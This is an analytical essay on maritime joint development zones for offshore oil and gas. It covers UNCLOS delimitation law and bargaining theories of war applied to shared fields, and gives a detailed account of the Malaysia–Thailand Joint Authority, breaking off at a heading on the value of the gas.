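# Maritime joint development zones and whether shared ownership reduces conflict between rivals

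## Overlapping claims to the seabed and what a joint development zone is

A joint development zone is an area of seabed without an agreed boundary in which two states agree to share the oil and gas, or the income from it. Malaysia and Thailand agreed to one in the Gulf of Thailand in 1979. Australia shared part of the Timor Sea first with Indonesia and then, from 2002, with East Timor. Both states keep their claims and postpone settling the boundary so that drilling can go ahead. Most have done so for the money, but some lawyers and diplomats have also hoped that sharing revenue would ease tension between states that still disagree about the boundary. In *The Joint Development of Offshore Oil and Gas*, the Japanese international lawyer Miyoshi (1999) described this possible effect as a by-product.

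### How two states come to claim the same seabed

A coastal state has near-full sovereignty over the first 12 nautical miles (22 km) off its shore. Further out it has rights to resources only, under two regimes of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). The exclusive economic zone, which a state has to proclaim, reaches up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from the coast and covers fish as well as minerals. The continental shelf covers the seabed and what lies beneath it. Under Articles 76 and 77 (United Nations, *Continental Shelf*), it extends to 200 nautical miles or, where the submerged edge of the continent lies further out, to that edge, within certain limits. The state has exclusive rights there without having to occupy or proclaim the shelf, and it keeps them even if it leaves the shelf unused for decades.

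The word "shelf" has different meanings in geology and law. Geologists use it for the shallow ledge between the shore and the point where the seabed starts to drop away, according to the United Nations' *Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (CLCS)*. The legal continental shelf can include deep seabed where there is no ledge.

Where two facing coasts lie less than 400 nautical miles apart, both states are entitled to some of the same seabed. Neighboring states on the same coast can also have overlapping claims, because they can disagree about the direction the boundary should take as it leaves the land. Islands add to the problem because rights over the seabed come from ownership of land, so a dispute about who owns an island is often also a dispute about the seabed around it.

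Most of these overlaps are not in open dispute. In the doctoral thesis *The Oil Blessing?*, O'Brien (2023) used a dataset of maritime neighbours to count 336 potential boundaries in 2016. States had not fully drawn 205 of them, but only 49 were in open dispute. *Obligations of States under Articles 74(3) and 83(3) of UNCLOS*, a project of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), also puts the share without an agreement at more than half. Miyoshi observed that disputes tend to surface when someone wants to drill.

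The states then usually disagree over which of two principles should set the boundary. The first is the median line, every point of which is equally distant from the two coasts. A 1958 convention on the continental shelf made it the default. The second is natural prolongation, under which the shelf belongs to the state whose land continues under the water to form it. In 1969 the International Court of Justice, ruling on the North Sea, declined to treat the median line as binding on states outside the 1958 convention and based a state's rights on the prolongation of its land. This helped any state whose wide, gentle shelf ended at a deep trench close to a neighbour's coast, because it could claim everything up to the trench, far past the halfway point. The neighbour would claim everything up to the median line, and the seabed between that line and the trench became an overlapping claims area.

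UNCLOS greatly weakened the geological argument. In *Joint Development of Common Offshore Oil and Gas Deposits*, Ong (1999) reads Article 76 to mean that a state's entitlement within 200 nautical miles now depends on distance from the coast, regardless of the seabed's geology. Older claims survived because a government that shrinks a published claim faces political damage at home. O'Brien notes that a median line drawn today would let Japan claim most of the joint zone that it and South Korea agreed on in 1974.

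Article 83 of the convention requires states to delimit the shelf by agreement, on the basis of international law, to reach an "equitable solution", but the convention gives no formula for drawing the line. O'Brien traces the article's wording to a compromise between a bloc that wanted the median line and a bloc that wanted equity. Judges have since adopted a three-step method, which the International Court of Justice set out in 2009. They draw a provisional median line, adjust it for relevant circumstances, and check that the result is not badly out of proportion to the lengths of the two coasts. Lawyers can still argue about every step, but judges almost never move the line because of oil. In its 1982 judgment on Tunisia and Libya, the Court reasoned that a country poor today might become rich tomorrow through a discovery. A government that cares about one field therefore has a reason to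 bargain instead of suing. It may also be able to stop its neighbour from suing, since the convention allows states to exclude boundary questions from compulsory binding proceedings. By 2023, 33 of the 140 coastal states party to the convention had done so.

### What states owe each other before there is a boundary

Until the states concerned agree on a boundary, Article 83(3) requires them to "make every effort to enter into provisional arrangements of a practical nature" and not to "jeopardize or hamper" the final agreement. Any such arrangement is "without prejudice to the final delimitation". Article 74(3) sets the same rules for the exclusive economic zone.

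Beckman and Bernard, in *Framework for the Joint Development of Hydrocarbon Resources*, read this duty as an obligation to negotiate in good faith and with some readiness to make concessions. The states do not have to reach an agreement, and they may choose whatever arrangement suits them, such as a joint zone, a shared fishery or a moratorium on all activity. Customary law does not oblige them to set up a joint zone either. A custom requires a constant and uniform practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it, and the practice on joint zones meets neither condition.

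The article was first tested in a dispute between Guyana and Suriname. Guyana had allowed the Canadian company CGX to drill in waters that Suriname also claimed, and in June 2000 Suriname's navy forced the rig out. Seven years later the tribunal in *Guyana/Suriname* drew a boundary that gave Guyana about 33,000 of the 51,000 square kilometres in dispute, according to the trade magazine Offshore. It also found that both states had breached both duties. Neither had made every effort to reach an interim arrangement, and both had jeopardized the final agreement, Guyana by permitting exploratory drilling and Suriname by threatening force when it could have sought talks or begun proceedings. The tribunal awarded Guyana no compensation. Its main concern was lasting physical change. A well permanently alters the seabed, while a seismic survey, which sends sound waves through the rock, does not.

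Later rulings have been more lenient toward states that go ahead with oil and gas activity in disputed waters. IBRU's *Offshore “Disputed-border” and “Cross-border” Hydrocarbon Deposits* (2023), a set of training slides for lawyers from Durham University's boundary research unit, covers the next two. In 2017 a tribunal found no breach by Ghana, whose licensees had drilled in waters that Côte d'Ivoire claimed. Ghana had obeyed an interim order to start no new drilling, and the tribunal ruled that the drilled area belonged to Ghana. In 2021 the International Court of Justice cleared Kenya, which had issued licences in waters that the court awarded to Somalia, because nothing done there had caused permanent physical damage. The duty of restraint thus limits drilling to some extent but does little to limit surveys or licences, and a state that feels sure of winning the area may decide to go ahead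 anyway.

The without-prejudice clause prevents a joint zone agreement from being used as evidence against either state's claim, and few states would sign one without it. In boundary law, conduct can count as evidence. When the International Court of Justice drew the line between Tunisia and Libya, it gave weight to the limits the two states had observed in granting oil concessions. Courts have since discounted such limits unless they rest on an express or tacit agreement between the parties. A treaty to share a zone is an express agreement, so without the clause a judge could later treat a state's signature as proof that it had conceded half the area or thought the neighbour's claim a good one. Under the clause, neither state renounces its own claim or recognizes the other's, and if the zone ends, each can resume the argument where it left off. Beckman and Bernard remark that since zones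 usually last 20 or 30 years or longer, signing amounts to shelving the dispute for a generation or two. The clause offers only legal protection, and a domestic audience may still see the agreement as a surrender.

### Why contested oil stays in the ground

Oil and gas sit under pressure in the pores of rock. A well lowers the pressure around it, so they flow towards it, even across a boundary. Two states above one reservoir can therefore each drain the other's share. American courts faced the same problem between landowners and applied the rule of capture, under which oil belongs to whoever brings it up on their own land, wherever it started. Owners had to drill fast or lose out, so they drilled wells that nobody needed. The race also wasted oil, because the natural pressure that drives it to the surface ran down too early and left behind a residue too expensive to recover. The writers Ong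 cites see the same danger in one-sided drilling between states.

Lawyers disagree about whether the rule of capture, which lets each state keep what it pumps from its own side, applies to a field that crosses an agreed boundary. IBRU reports a consensus that the rule does not apply in disputed waters, because unilateral extraction would breach the duty of restraint. A claimant can still drill and risk a lawsuit or a naval response, but it usually waits because oil companies do.

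Developing an offshore field takes years of surveys and exploratory drilling, and the platform then needs many more years of output to pay for itself. Exploration often fails even where ownership is clear. O'Brien cites an Australian study in which about 35 per cent of exploratory wells in untried offshore areas succeeded in the 2000s. In disputed waters, a company also risks finding that the government that issued its licence does not own the seabed. Kenya's disputed blocks shrank by 74.7 per cent when the Court drew the boundary with Somalia. After the ruling on Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, the two states and several companies had to redraw almost all their existing blocks.

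O'Brien's list of boundary disputes that went to binding settlement shows the same pattern. When the dispute predated interest in oil, no case involved a discovery inside the disputed area. The sample is small and leaves out every dispute that never reached a court or tribunal. Still, a plausible explanation is that companies stay away from disputed areas or that one of the governments keeps them out. Some firms do take the risk, as CGX and Ghana's licensees did.

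### Joint zones and their near relations

Miyoshi defined joint development as an "inter-governmental arrangement of a provisional nature" for exploring or exploiting the oil and gas of the seabed beyond the territorial sea. This excludes ventures between a government and a private company. O'Brien's thesis defines a joint zone as a maritime area where two states agree to share non-living resources, or only the revenue from them. O'Brien also requires the states to sign before their boundary is drawn, though the same treaty may go on to draw it. This definition excludes zones for fishing alone, conservation zones, and clauses that only require a state to consult its neighbour before drilling near the boundary.

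Unitization is similar to joint development, but it applies where states already have a boundary and a single field lies across it. They run the field as one project under one operator and divide the output according to how much of the deposit lies on each side. Britain and Norway, which had agreed on their North Sea boundary in 1965, did this for the Frigg gas field in 1976. The partners may argue about how much lies on each side, and engineers can revise their estimates as they learn more about the rock, but neither country's claim to the seabed is in question.

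Under permanent joint sovereignty, two states own an area together and have no plan to divide it. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia extended the neutral zone between them out to sea on these terms in the 1960s. Revenue sharing alone is a much more limited arrangement, in which one state manages the resource and the other receives part of the income. In 1958 Bahrain and Saudi Arabia settled a disputed boundary along the edge of an oilfield and agreed to share the income from the field, which lay on the Saudi side.

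O'Brien's thesis nevertheless includes both the Kuwaiti and the Bahraini arrangements among its 27 joint zones, because the parties signed them before they had a boundary. It groups the 27 zones by what later happened to the boundary.

| Boundary in the area of the zone | Agreements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Left open; the zone covers all or part of the overlap | 10 | Malaysia–Thailand, 1979 |
| Settled, running through the zone | 7 | France–Spain, 1974 |
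| Settled, running along one side of the zone | 2 | Bahrain–Saudi Arabia, 1958 |
| Apparently settled, but the terms remain unpublished | 1 | Malaysia–Brunei, 2009 |
| Permanent joint sovereignty, or close to it | 4 | Kuwait–Saudi Arabia, 1963 |
| Overlap due entirely to disputed islands | 2 | Argentina–United Kingdom, 1995 |
| Zone beyond either state's earlier claims | 1 | Saudi Arabia–Sudan, 1974 |

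Only ten of the 27 zones fit the usual picture of two states sharing seabed without settling the boundary, though the two island cases come close. This classification is debatable, because O'Brien records a settled boundary through the Australia–Indonesia zone of 1989 and the Malaysia–Vietnam zone of 1992, while Miyoshi lists both among the zones without a boundary.

Published totals differ for similar reasons. Miyoshi's survey covered 14 agreements, eight without a boundary and six with one. Ong's list from the same year has 18 pairs of states, in part because it includes the Frigg field and two agreements on land, one between Austria and Czechoslovakia and one between the two Yemens. O'Brien's list of 27 includes ten agreements from 2000 or later and three older ones that Miyoshi left out. IBRU gives the total as "over 20". O'Brien treats two agreements between the same states over the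 same area as one, so counting every treaty and protocol would give a higher total. Counting only zones that governments put into effect would give a much lower one, since O'Brien could confirm 15. A success rate for joint zones is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which list it is based on.

### What every zone has to settle

Much of the difficulty lies in agreeing on the zone's area. A zone may cover the whole overlap, as the Malaysia–Thailand zone does, or only part of it. Either way, each government has to state the limits and legal basis of its claim, and some prefer to stay vague. Good geological information can make the bargaining harder. Beckman and Bernard explain that if the oil lies mostly where one state has the stronger claim, that state will press for a small zone that leaves the oil under its control, or for more than half of the proceeds. Its neighbour will want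 a zone wide enough to include the oil.

Many partners divide the governments' income equally, but some do not. The Timor Sea Treaty of 2002, for example, gave East Timor 90 per cent. Which income they divide can matter as much as the percentage. Most agreements split the income at the wellhead, which works adequately for oil. But gas needs a pipeline and often a liquefaction plant, and the jobs, taxes and tariffs from those go mainly to the country where they are built. Partners whose agreements do not address these benefits have often had trouble approving a development plan.

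Joint development zones are commonly managed in one of three ways. In the simplest, one state runs the zone and pays the other its share. This model fell out of favour because the state without control feared it was conceding jurisdiction, though Brunei and Malaysia returned to it in 2009. More often, the states require their nominated oil companies to form joint ventures. The most demanding model, which Malaysia and Thailand chose, is a joint authority with its own legal personality and the power to issue licences.

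Which state's law applies in a joint zone depends largely on who manages the zone. Adopting one state's petroleum law saves much work, and the other state may agree to it if its own claim is weak or it has less experience regulating oil. Two states with equally good claims usually have to write a separate code. They must choose, for instance, between concessions, which give a company exclusive rights to explore and produce in a defined area, and production-sharing contracts, under which the company recovers its costs from output and divides the rest with the owner. They must also decide what happens to licences either state has already issued, and whose courts will try crimes committed on a platform.

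The treaty's term has to fit the life of an oilfield. It can take 40 or 50 years to get from the first survey to the removal of the last installation, and agreements of that length are normal. A long term reassures investors, but a fixed end date gives a state a reason to stall if it expects to do better under the law once the zone lapses. South Korea suspects Japan of stalling over their 1974 zone, whose term ends in 2028. The treaty also needs rules for leaving early and settling disputes. Negotiators can try to provide for all this at the start or sign a short agreement on the essentials. The short agreement is easier to reach, but the partners then have to settle the open questions later, when either can hold up the work by withholding its consent.

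## The argument that a shared stake restrains rivals

The lawyer Davenport (2011), in *Joint Development in Asia*, proposed that the states with claims around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea share the oil without prejudice to those claims, and expected this to do much to ease tension. Behind such hopes lies the idea of a shared stake, a continuing income or right that each side would lose if the arrangement broke down. For a shared stake to hold back two states that might otherwise fight, six things have to be true:

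1. The field is worth much more in peace than in dispute.
2. The states can divide the income even where they cannot divide sovereignty.
3. A state that attacked would lose its share.
4. Neither state can get the full value alone.
5. The share does not itself make one state much stronger than the other.
6. Each state can expect the arrangement to last.

### Why a split can beat a fight

Many political scientists treat war as a failure of bargaining. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) started from the fact that both sides suffer losses when they fight. They could avoid those losses by agreeing beforehand on a division equivalent to what they expect from a war. A deal that both prefer to war should therefore exist, and a theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach it.

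An invented oilfield shows the logic. Suppose the field will yield 100 if states A and B develop it in peace, but only 70 after a war, because fighting wrecks equipment and scares off companies. The winner would take the whole field. A would win with probability 0.6, and the war would cost each side 25. On average, fighting is then worth:

- to A, 0.6 × 70 − 25 = 17
- to B, 0.4 × 70 − 25 = 3

Any split that gives A between 17 and 97 leaves both sides better off than war. Of that range of 80, the two sides' war costs account for 50 and damage to the field for the other 30. Both sides bear costs in any war, so the oilfield's fragility adds only the 30.

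The extra room matters when states misjudge their chances. In a similar example from Fearon, two states divide $100, and a war would cost each $20 but leave the money intact. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, so no split can satisfy both. Two equally overconfident states with the oilfield would each expect 70 − 25 = 45 from fighting, so both would still prefer a split that gave A between 45 and 55 to war.

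The main difficulty with resting the case on the value of peace is that wars still happen. A wide range of acceptable splits means that a deal exists, but the states may not find it. Each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each can gain in negotiation by exaggerating. In Fearon's example, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders understood the military balance much better than Russia's did. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without spoiling the plan. A patient state may also lose less from a dispute than the earlier example suggests, because oil left in the ground will still be there later unless a neighbour drains it.

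Supporters of joint zones cite the second premise most readily. Meierding (2017), in *Joint development in the South China Sea*, quotes Ma Ying-jeou, then president of Taiwan, as saying that "although sovereignty cannot be divided, resources can still be shared."

Fearon doubted that many disputes are indivisible by nature, because states can pay each other, trade concessions on other matters or take turns. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and in principle two candidates could have alternated. Nobody seems to have proposed this, because alternating kings would have been unworkable in domestic politics. Nationalism has likewise made land harder to trade than it was when princes bought and sold it.

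Powell (2006) went further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that two sides can reach a deal even over something they cannot divide, by drawing lots for it. If A and B drew lots for the whole field at odds of 0.6 to 0.4, they could expect 60 and 40, compared with 17 and 3 from a war at the same odds. But no authority above states can make the loser accept the result. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem, in which a deal that suits both sides fails because one of them would later have reason to break it.

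If Fearon and Powell are right, easily divided oil income solves less than it seems to. The obstacle may be what the public will tolerate or whether the partner will keep its word, and neither depends on how the income is split. Powell cites work by Goddard and by Hassner on how territory comes to look indivisible through the arguments leaders use to justify their claims and the length of a dispute.

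### Whether the loss would deter an attack

The third premise is that the income a state would give up by fighting, an opportunity cost of war, deters it from fighting. Most of the theoretical work on this concerns trade, but the same logic applies to a shared field. Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, questioned whether the possible loss of trade prevents conflict, and Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, argued that opportunity costs generally cannot deter disputes. A rival that knows about these costs can demand more. If fighting would cost B an extra 10, A can demand 10 more before B resists, which leaves B as close to war as before.

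Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found a mistake in this reasoning. A also loses income if B refuses, so A should not use its full advantage. They reworked an example from Gartzke and colleagues in which two states with equal chances of victory divide 100. War would cost A 20 and B anything from 0 to 40, but A does not know B's figure. A does best to offer B 40. B refuses only if war would cost it less than 10, so the risk of war is 25 per cent. Now suppose peaceful relations bring each side a further 10. A still does best to offer 40, but B now gets 50 in all from peace. That is as much as B could expect from a war that cost it nothing, so it always accepts.

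In the general model, war costs lie between 0 and 1. Gains from peaceful relations reduce the risk of war from (1 − c)/2 to (1 − c − b₁ − b₂)/2, where c is A's cost of war and b₁ and b₂ are the two sides' gains. If the gains are large enough, the risk drops to zero. The algebra is sound, so the claim that opportunity costs make no difference fails even under its own assumptions. But the reduction depends on the size of the gains, so a share worth little compared with the stakes of the wider dispute would barely change the risk.

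It also matters who bears the loss. Powell describes a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power by fighting and winning than by settling. Such a faction may choose war even though the country as a whole loses, because it prefers a large share of a smaller total. Oil income that goes to the national treasury may not restrain leaders in that position.

Gartzke and colleagues had another explanation for why states with close economic ties fight less. A state can show resolve without force by breaking off a profitable relationship, because doing so is costly. Polachek and Xiang point out that the signal works only because the state loses something by the break, so the explanation still depends on opportunity costs. If this applies to joint zones, a government in a crisis might suspend meetings or withhold a licence instead of sending ships. A suspended zone could then mean either that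 the arrangement has failed or that it has given the two governments a way to show resolve without fighting.

A shared stake restrains a state only if the state would lose the income by driving out its partner. The usual obstacles to drilling alone, such as wary investors and a hostile neighbour, can be much greater for one partner than for the other. A state with a capable national oil company and a strong navy needs foreign investors less and is less afraid of being chased away. It may be able to drill on its own side of the median line, as Meierding reports that China has done in the East China Sea. If only the weaker partner needs the zone, the stronger one can extract concessions by threatening to leave.

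### Shares that change the balance of power

A state that shares oil with a rival helps pay for the rival's navy. Meierding calls oil a strategic resource and warns that reallocating it could upset a finely balanced relationship. The same problem is sharper with land. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns held out largely because they could not trust Stalin to stop there, which led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

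Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where each gain improves the winner's military odds in the next round. In the model, the losing side never fights early to avoid growing too weak, as long as its odds worsen smoothly as it gives up land, because the other side keeps its demands just small enough that yielding is no worse than fighting. War becomes possible when a small transfer brings a sudden jump in strength, for example because it puts an army across a river or mountain range.

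Powell showed that even a sudden shift in military power need not lead to war if war destroys part of what the states are fighting over. If war destroys a fraction d, fighting is certain only when a state's chance of winning jumps by at least d/(1 − d), or about 43 percentage points for a field that would lose 30 per cent of its value. Oil revenue arrives over decades and is unlikely to cause a jump that large, though control of an island beside a shipping lane might. Even when power shifts smoothly, the weaker state can lose nearly everything without a war, as it does in Fearon's model when territory strongly affects the chance of winning.

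### When one partner expects to grow stronger

The last premise is that a long future makes cooperation easier, because states that will deal with each other for years can punish a broken promise later. Many scholars have concluded this. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and a long future makes agreement harder. An extra tenth of the revenue is worth 2 if a zone will yield 20 in total, and 10 if it will yield 100. The longer the states expect a zone to last, the more reason each has to hold out for better terms.

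A more dangerous problem arises when the balance of power is shifting. In the oilfield example, suppose that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9. Fighting will then be worth 0.1 × 70 − 25 = −18 to B, so A can offer B nothing and B will still do better to accept than to fight. B can foresee this, and an attack today is worth 3 to it, so it may prefer to attack now unless it can count on receiving more than that from the zone. Since offshore fields earn nothing for years, B might well receive nothing before A grows stronger. With these numbers, A could cheaply remove B's incentive to attack by paying it a little over 3 in cash when they sign.

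If war is less costly, A must give B much more to prevent an attack. If war costs each side 5 instead of 25, fighting is worth 23 to B today and 2 after A grows stronger. Suppose the field earns 5 a year for 20 years and A's strength rises after the second year. A could give B all the income from the first two years, which is 10, but would then have no reason to leave B more than about 2. B would get 12 in total, compared with 23 from attacking immediately, so A would have to find at least another 11 from somewhere else.

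In the 1995 article, Fearon derived the general condition for such a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. The prize in the model yields the same benefit in every period without end, and war leaves it undamaged. B attacks, even if A offers it everything in the first period, when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is B's cost of war. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the states value the next period relative to the present one. As δ approaches 1, smaller shifts are enough, so in this model the patience that helps states keep a bargain also makes a declining state readier to attack.

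In this model, B fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once A is stronger, not a later invasion. B can fear this without thinking A especially greedy or dishonest, because A will have the same incentive to demand more whatever its intentions are today. Fearon saw something similar in German leaders' worries about the growth of Russian power in 1914. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to the promise once it was stronger.

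Powell's version is less pessimistic. He showed that war is certain when the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than the two sides save by not fighting, which is called the bargaining surplus. In the original oilfield example, the amount A could secure by fighting rises by only 21, from 17 to 38, while the surplus is 80. After the shift, A would still rather leave B up to 62 than go to war. Peace is therefore possible, but B cannot make A leave it anything.

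A joint zone could protect B's share if A cannot run the field alone. Suppose the treaty gives A a share worth 60. If expelling B would make companies abandon the project and reduce the field's value to A to 50, A does better to keep paying B, however strong A's navy becomes. If A could still get 70 after expelling B, the treaty is in danger. B's future share is secure only as long as A needs B's cooperation, and that need may fade once the wells and pipelines are in place.

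Rivals that share a field still pay for their armed forces. Powell notes that a state may come to prefer one war to paying indefinitely to deter an enemy. President Eisenhower raised that possibility in 1953, when considering the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. Income from a joint zone could help cover these costs, but it would not remove the threat that made the spending necessary.

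### Three ways a zone might reduce conflict

People who credit joint zones with keeping the peace may mean any of three effects. The most modest is that a zone removes a trigger for clashes. In disputed waters, exploration by one claimant often provokes another. Davenport writes that in March 2011 Chinese patrol boats reportedly ordered exploration vessels licensed by the Philippines to leave an area near the Reed Bank. Once two states have agreed who may drill and where, neither has to send ships to stop the other. The zone need not earn money for this to work, and a moratorium on drilling might work just as well.

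If a joint development zone removes a trigger for conflict, clashes over drilling and surveys should be rarer there than in similar waters without one. Clashes over fish or islands could continue as before. A lack of clashes is weak evidence that a zone works if nobody had tried to drill there before it was set up.

Deterrence through loss is a stronger claim. It depends on all six premises and on both sides already receiving income or confidently expecting it. If the claim holds, the partners should show restraint even in disputes unrelated to oil, since an attack over an island would also end the payments. The restraint should be greatest where the income makes up a large part of a state's budget, and weaken as the field runs dry. Records of leaders weighing the lost revenue during a crisis would be better evidence than the absence of war, because most neighbours are at peace in most years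 anyway.

The third effect is a general improvement in relations. Functionalists, who believe that economic cooperation can ease political disputes, hope that governments that manage a field together will come to trust each other and then take on harder questions, perhaps including sovereignty. Meierding finds this hope among supporters of joint development in the South China Sea but believes that rivals cannot run an oilfield together until they have begun to settle their political differences. Leaders of rival states expect to be cheated and tend to assume that one side's gain is the other's loss, while their publics may see joint development as "sharing with the enemy".

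The order of events can help decide between the two accounts. If the functionalists are right, cooperation on unrelated matters should grow after the joint work begins, and by more than it does between states that started on equally good terms without a zone. If good relations come first, they should start to improve before the states sign. The dates can mislead if earlier events are left out. North and South Yemen pledged in April 1988 to work towards unification, agreed to share oil that November, and united 18 months later. Without the April pledge, the sequence would seem to strongly support functionalism.

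## Equal shares under one authority in the Malaysia–Thailand zone

The Malaysia–Thailand zone in the Gulf of Thailand works much as its founders intended. A joint authority awards the contracts, companies have produced gas there since 2005, and the two governments divide the income equally. Whether the zone has also kept the two countries from fighting is harder to tell, because they were on good terms before they signed the agreement.

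### How the overlap arose

In 1968 Thailand announced 19 exploration blocks in the Gulf, and Malaysia gave the American company Esso an area next to them. Three years later Esso found gas in seabed that Thailand would claim in 1973, according to *40 Years of Shared Prosperity*, an anniversary history by the Malaysia-Thailand Joint Authority, which runs the zone. By then the two governments had agreed on the part of the boundary nearest the coast, which is 38 nautical miles (70 km) long according to Sovereign Limits' *Malaysia–Thailand*. They later wrote this line into a 1979 treaty on the continental shelf, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the Kingdom of Thailand and Malaysia*.

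Further out, the two countries disagreed about whether Ko Losin, a tiny rocky islet, should affect the seabed boundary. Malaysia did not dispute that the islet was Thai, but it refused to accept so small an islet as a basis for Thailand's seabed claim. The two countries' claims overlapped in a wedge of about 7,250 square kilometres, some 150 km off the Malaysian city of Kota Bharu.

The American firm Texas Pacific, which held a Thai licence, drilled a well in the overlap in 1976. Thailand refused to let another of its licensees, Triton, drill before the two states had resolved the boundary, and in 1978 both governments suspended all exploration in the overlap.

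The boundary talks deadlocked the same year. Malaysia's home affairs minister, Ghazali Shafie, then visited the Thai prime minister in Bangkok. By his own account, he asked over tea, "Why don't we drink from the same well?" He wrote down a plan for a jointly owned authority with a 50:50 split, and both governments had approved it by that night. The two prime ministers signed a memorandum in Chiang Mai on 21 February 1979.

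The memorandum took effect that October and was to last 50 years. It provided for an authority that would exercise both states' rights over oil, gas and other non-living resources in the zone, with costs and benefits split equally. Fishing stayed outside the arrangement, and licences that either government had already granted remained valid. The authority would close if the two states agreed on a boundary within the 50 years, and would otherwise continue.

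### Eleven years of argument over oil law

The memorandum covered only the essentials, and officials needed another eleven years to agree on the rest. Much of the delay came from differences between the two countries' oil laws. Thailand granted companies concessions and collected royalties and taxes from them. Malaysia had given all its petroleum to a national company, Petronas, in 1974. Petronas hired other firms under production-sharing contracts, which Thailand had never used and which let Petronas approve the firms' plans and spending.

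The choice would decide how much power the new authority had. Under the Malaysian model it would award contracts and manage the companies, whereas under concessions it would do little more than collect money. Thailand had rarely given so much power to a body outside a minister's direct control, and its negotiators were slow to do so here.

Thai concessions that Texas Pacific and Triton already held inside the zone made matters worse. The two governments had promised in the memorandum to respect these concessions, but Malaysia wanted both companies to switch to production sharing. In 1986, seven years after the signing, the companies were still rejecting joint operations and insisting that Thailand honour the concessions. Thai officials worried about the companies' contractual rights, and Malaysia did not want the authority to be liable for a breach. One proposal would have let Triton keep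 part of its block to itself on Thai terms while the rest of the zone switched to production sharing.

Thailand's state oil company, PTTEP, eventually took over Texas Pacific's concession. Triton accepted a half share in its old block, A-18, under a production-sharing contract, and Petronas's exploration arm took the other half. PTTEP and Petronas were to share the remaining blocks, B-17 and C-19. In July 1989 officials agreed on a financial formula that mixed the two systems, and the foreign ministers signed the agreement setting up the authority in May 1990.

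Malaysia's parliament then passed the *Malaysia-Thailand Joint Authority Act 1990*, and Thailand's passed a matching law, the *Thailand-Malaysia Joint Authority Act B.E. 2533* (1990). Both laws took effect together in January 1991. The authority signed its first contracts in 1994. Gas began to flow in 2005, about 26 years after the memorandum.

Some observers blamed the delay on a loss of political will after the two prime ministers who had signed the memorandum left office. Former officials deny this and say the work was complicated. They have an interest in saying so, but the long disputes over contracts and licences fit their explanation. Malaysia and Thailand agreed on equal shares in an evening and then spent a decade on the details, although neither regarded the other as an enemy. Hostile states that wanted to copy the zone would have to do the same work with much less goodwill.

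### How the Joint Authority decides

Malaysia and Thailand's *1990 Agreement* created a 14-member board for the Malaysia-Thailand Joint Authority, with each government appointing a co-chairman and six other members. A meeting needs at least ten members, so neither country can hold one alone. The two co-chairmen make the decisions and must do so jointly, so each has a veto. Rahamat Bivi Yusoff, a Malaysian co-chair, writes in the Authority's history that the two meet privately before each board meeting to reach a common position. Malaysians and Thais each hold four of the Authority's eight management posts, and the job of chief executive has mostly alternated between them.

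The authority can run existing contracts on its own. It approves the contractors' work programmes, budgets and production plans, audits their books, and awards contracts for goods and services. Larger decisions need the approval of both governments:

- every contract to explore or produce
- the authority's annual budget and its organization
- the appointment of its chief executive and deputy
- any change to the standard shares of output
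- any borrowing

These approvals largely address Thailand's original worry about handing over power. They also mean that each country can veto a contract in two ways, through its co-chairman or through its government.

If the governments disagree about the agreement itself, they negotiate. After three months, either can refer the matter to the two prime ministers, who jointly decide how to settle it. No court or arbitrator can resolve a deadlock unless the prime ministers choose one. Companies have better protection, since either party to a production-sharing contract can take a dispute to a panel of three arbitrators.

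A straight line divides the zone for civil and criminal cases. Thai courts have jurisdiction to the north-west of it and Malaysian courts to the south-east. The coordinates in the Malaysian Act put almost exactly half of the zone on each side. A platform that straddles the line counts as belonging to the country on whose side most of it stands.

The line does not affect who owns the seabed. Under the Act, Malaysia keeps its sovereign rights over the whole zone. It accepts Thai jurisdiction in the north-west only as long as Thailand recognizes Malaysian jurisdiction in the south-east, and its consent ends when the agreement does. Each state can thus let the other's police and judges into an area it claims without affecting its claim.

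In customs and tax matters, both countries' officers have powers throughout the zone. Approved equipment enters duty-free. On other goods, importers pay each country half its usual rate. If someone breaks the customs laws of both countries, the country whose officers make the first arrest or seizure has jurisdiction.

### Dividing 100 units of output

Suppose a contractor produces 100 units (for gas, 100 units of sales income). Under the 1990 agreement, it pays the authority a royalty of 10 and keeps 50 to recover its costs. The contractor and the authority split the remaining 40 equally as profit. The authority therefore receives 30 in all, or 15 for each government.

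| | Contractor | Malaysia | Thailand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Cost recovery | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Profit | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 15 | 15 | 100 |

The authority pays its own expenses out of its share of the profit, so the governments receive slightly less than 15 each.

The agreement sets the share for costs at a flat 50 per cent, but the authority's history describes it as a maximum. The difference matters once a contractor has recovered its heavy early spending. If its costs came to only 30, the profit would be 60, and each government would receive 5 in royalty and 15 in profit.

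Each government also collects half of the contractor's income tax, which is zero for the first eight years of production, 10 per cent for the next seven and 20 per cent after that. If the contractor's taxable income equals its profit share of 20, each government receives an extra 1 from the ninth year and an extra 2 from the sixteenth, when its total reaches 17. If one government collects more tax than the other, the authority adjusts its payments to them to even out the difference. The contractor also pays the authority a research levy of 0.35 and a 10 per cent duty on any profit oil it sells outside the two countries.

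This formula applies regardless of where in the zone the gas lies or whose claim is stronger. Thailand and Malaysia earn the same amount from a discovery at the Malaysian end, so neither government has a financial reason to steer drilling towards its own side.

### What the gas is worth

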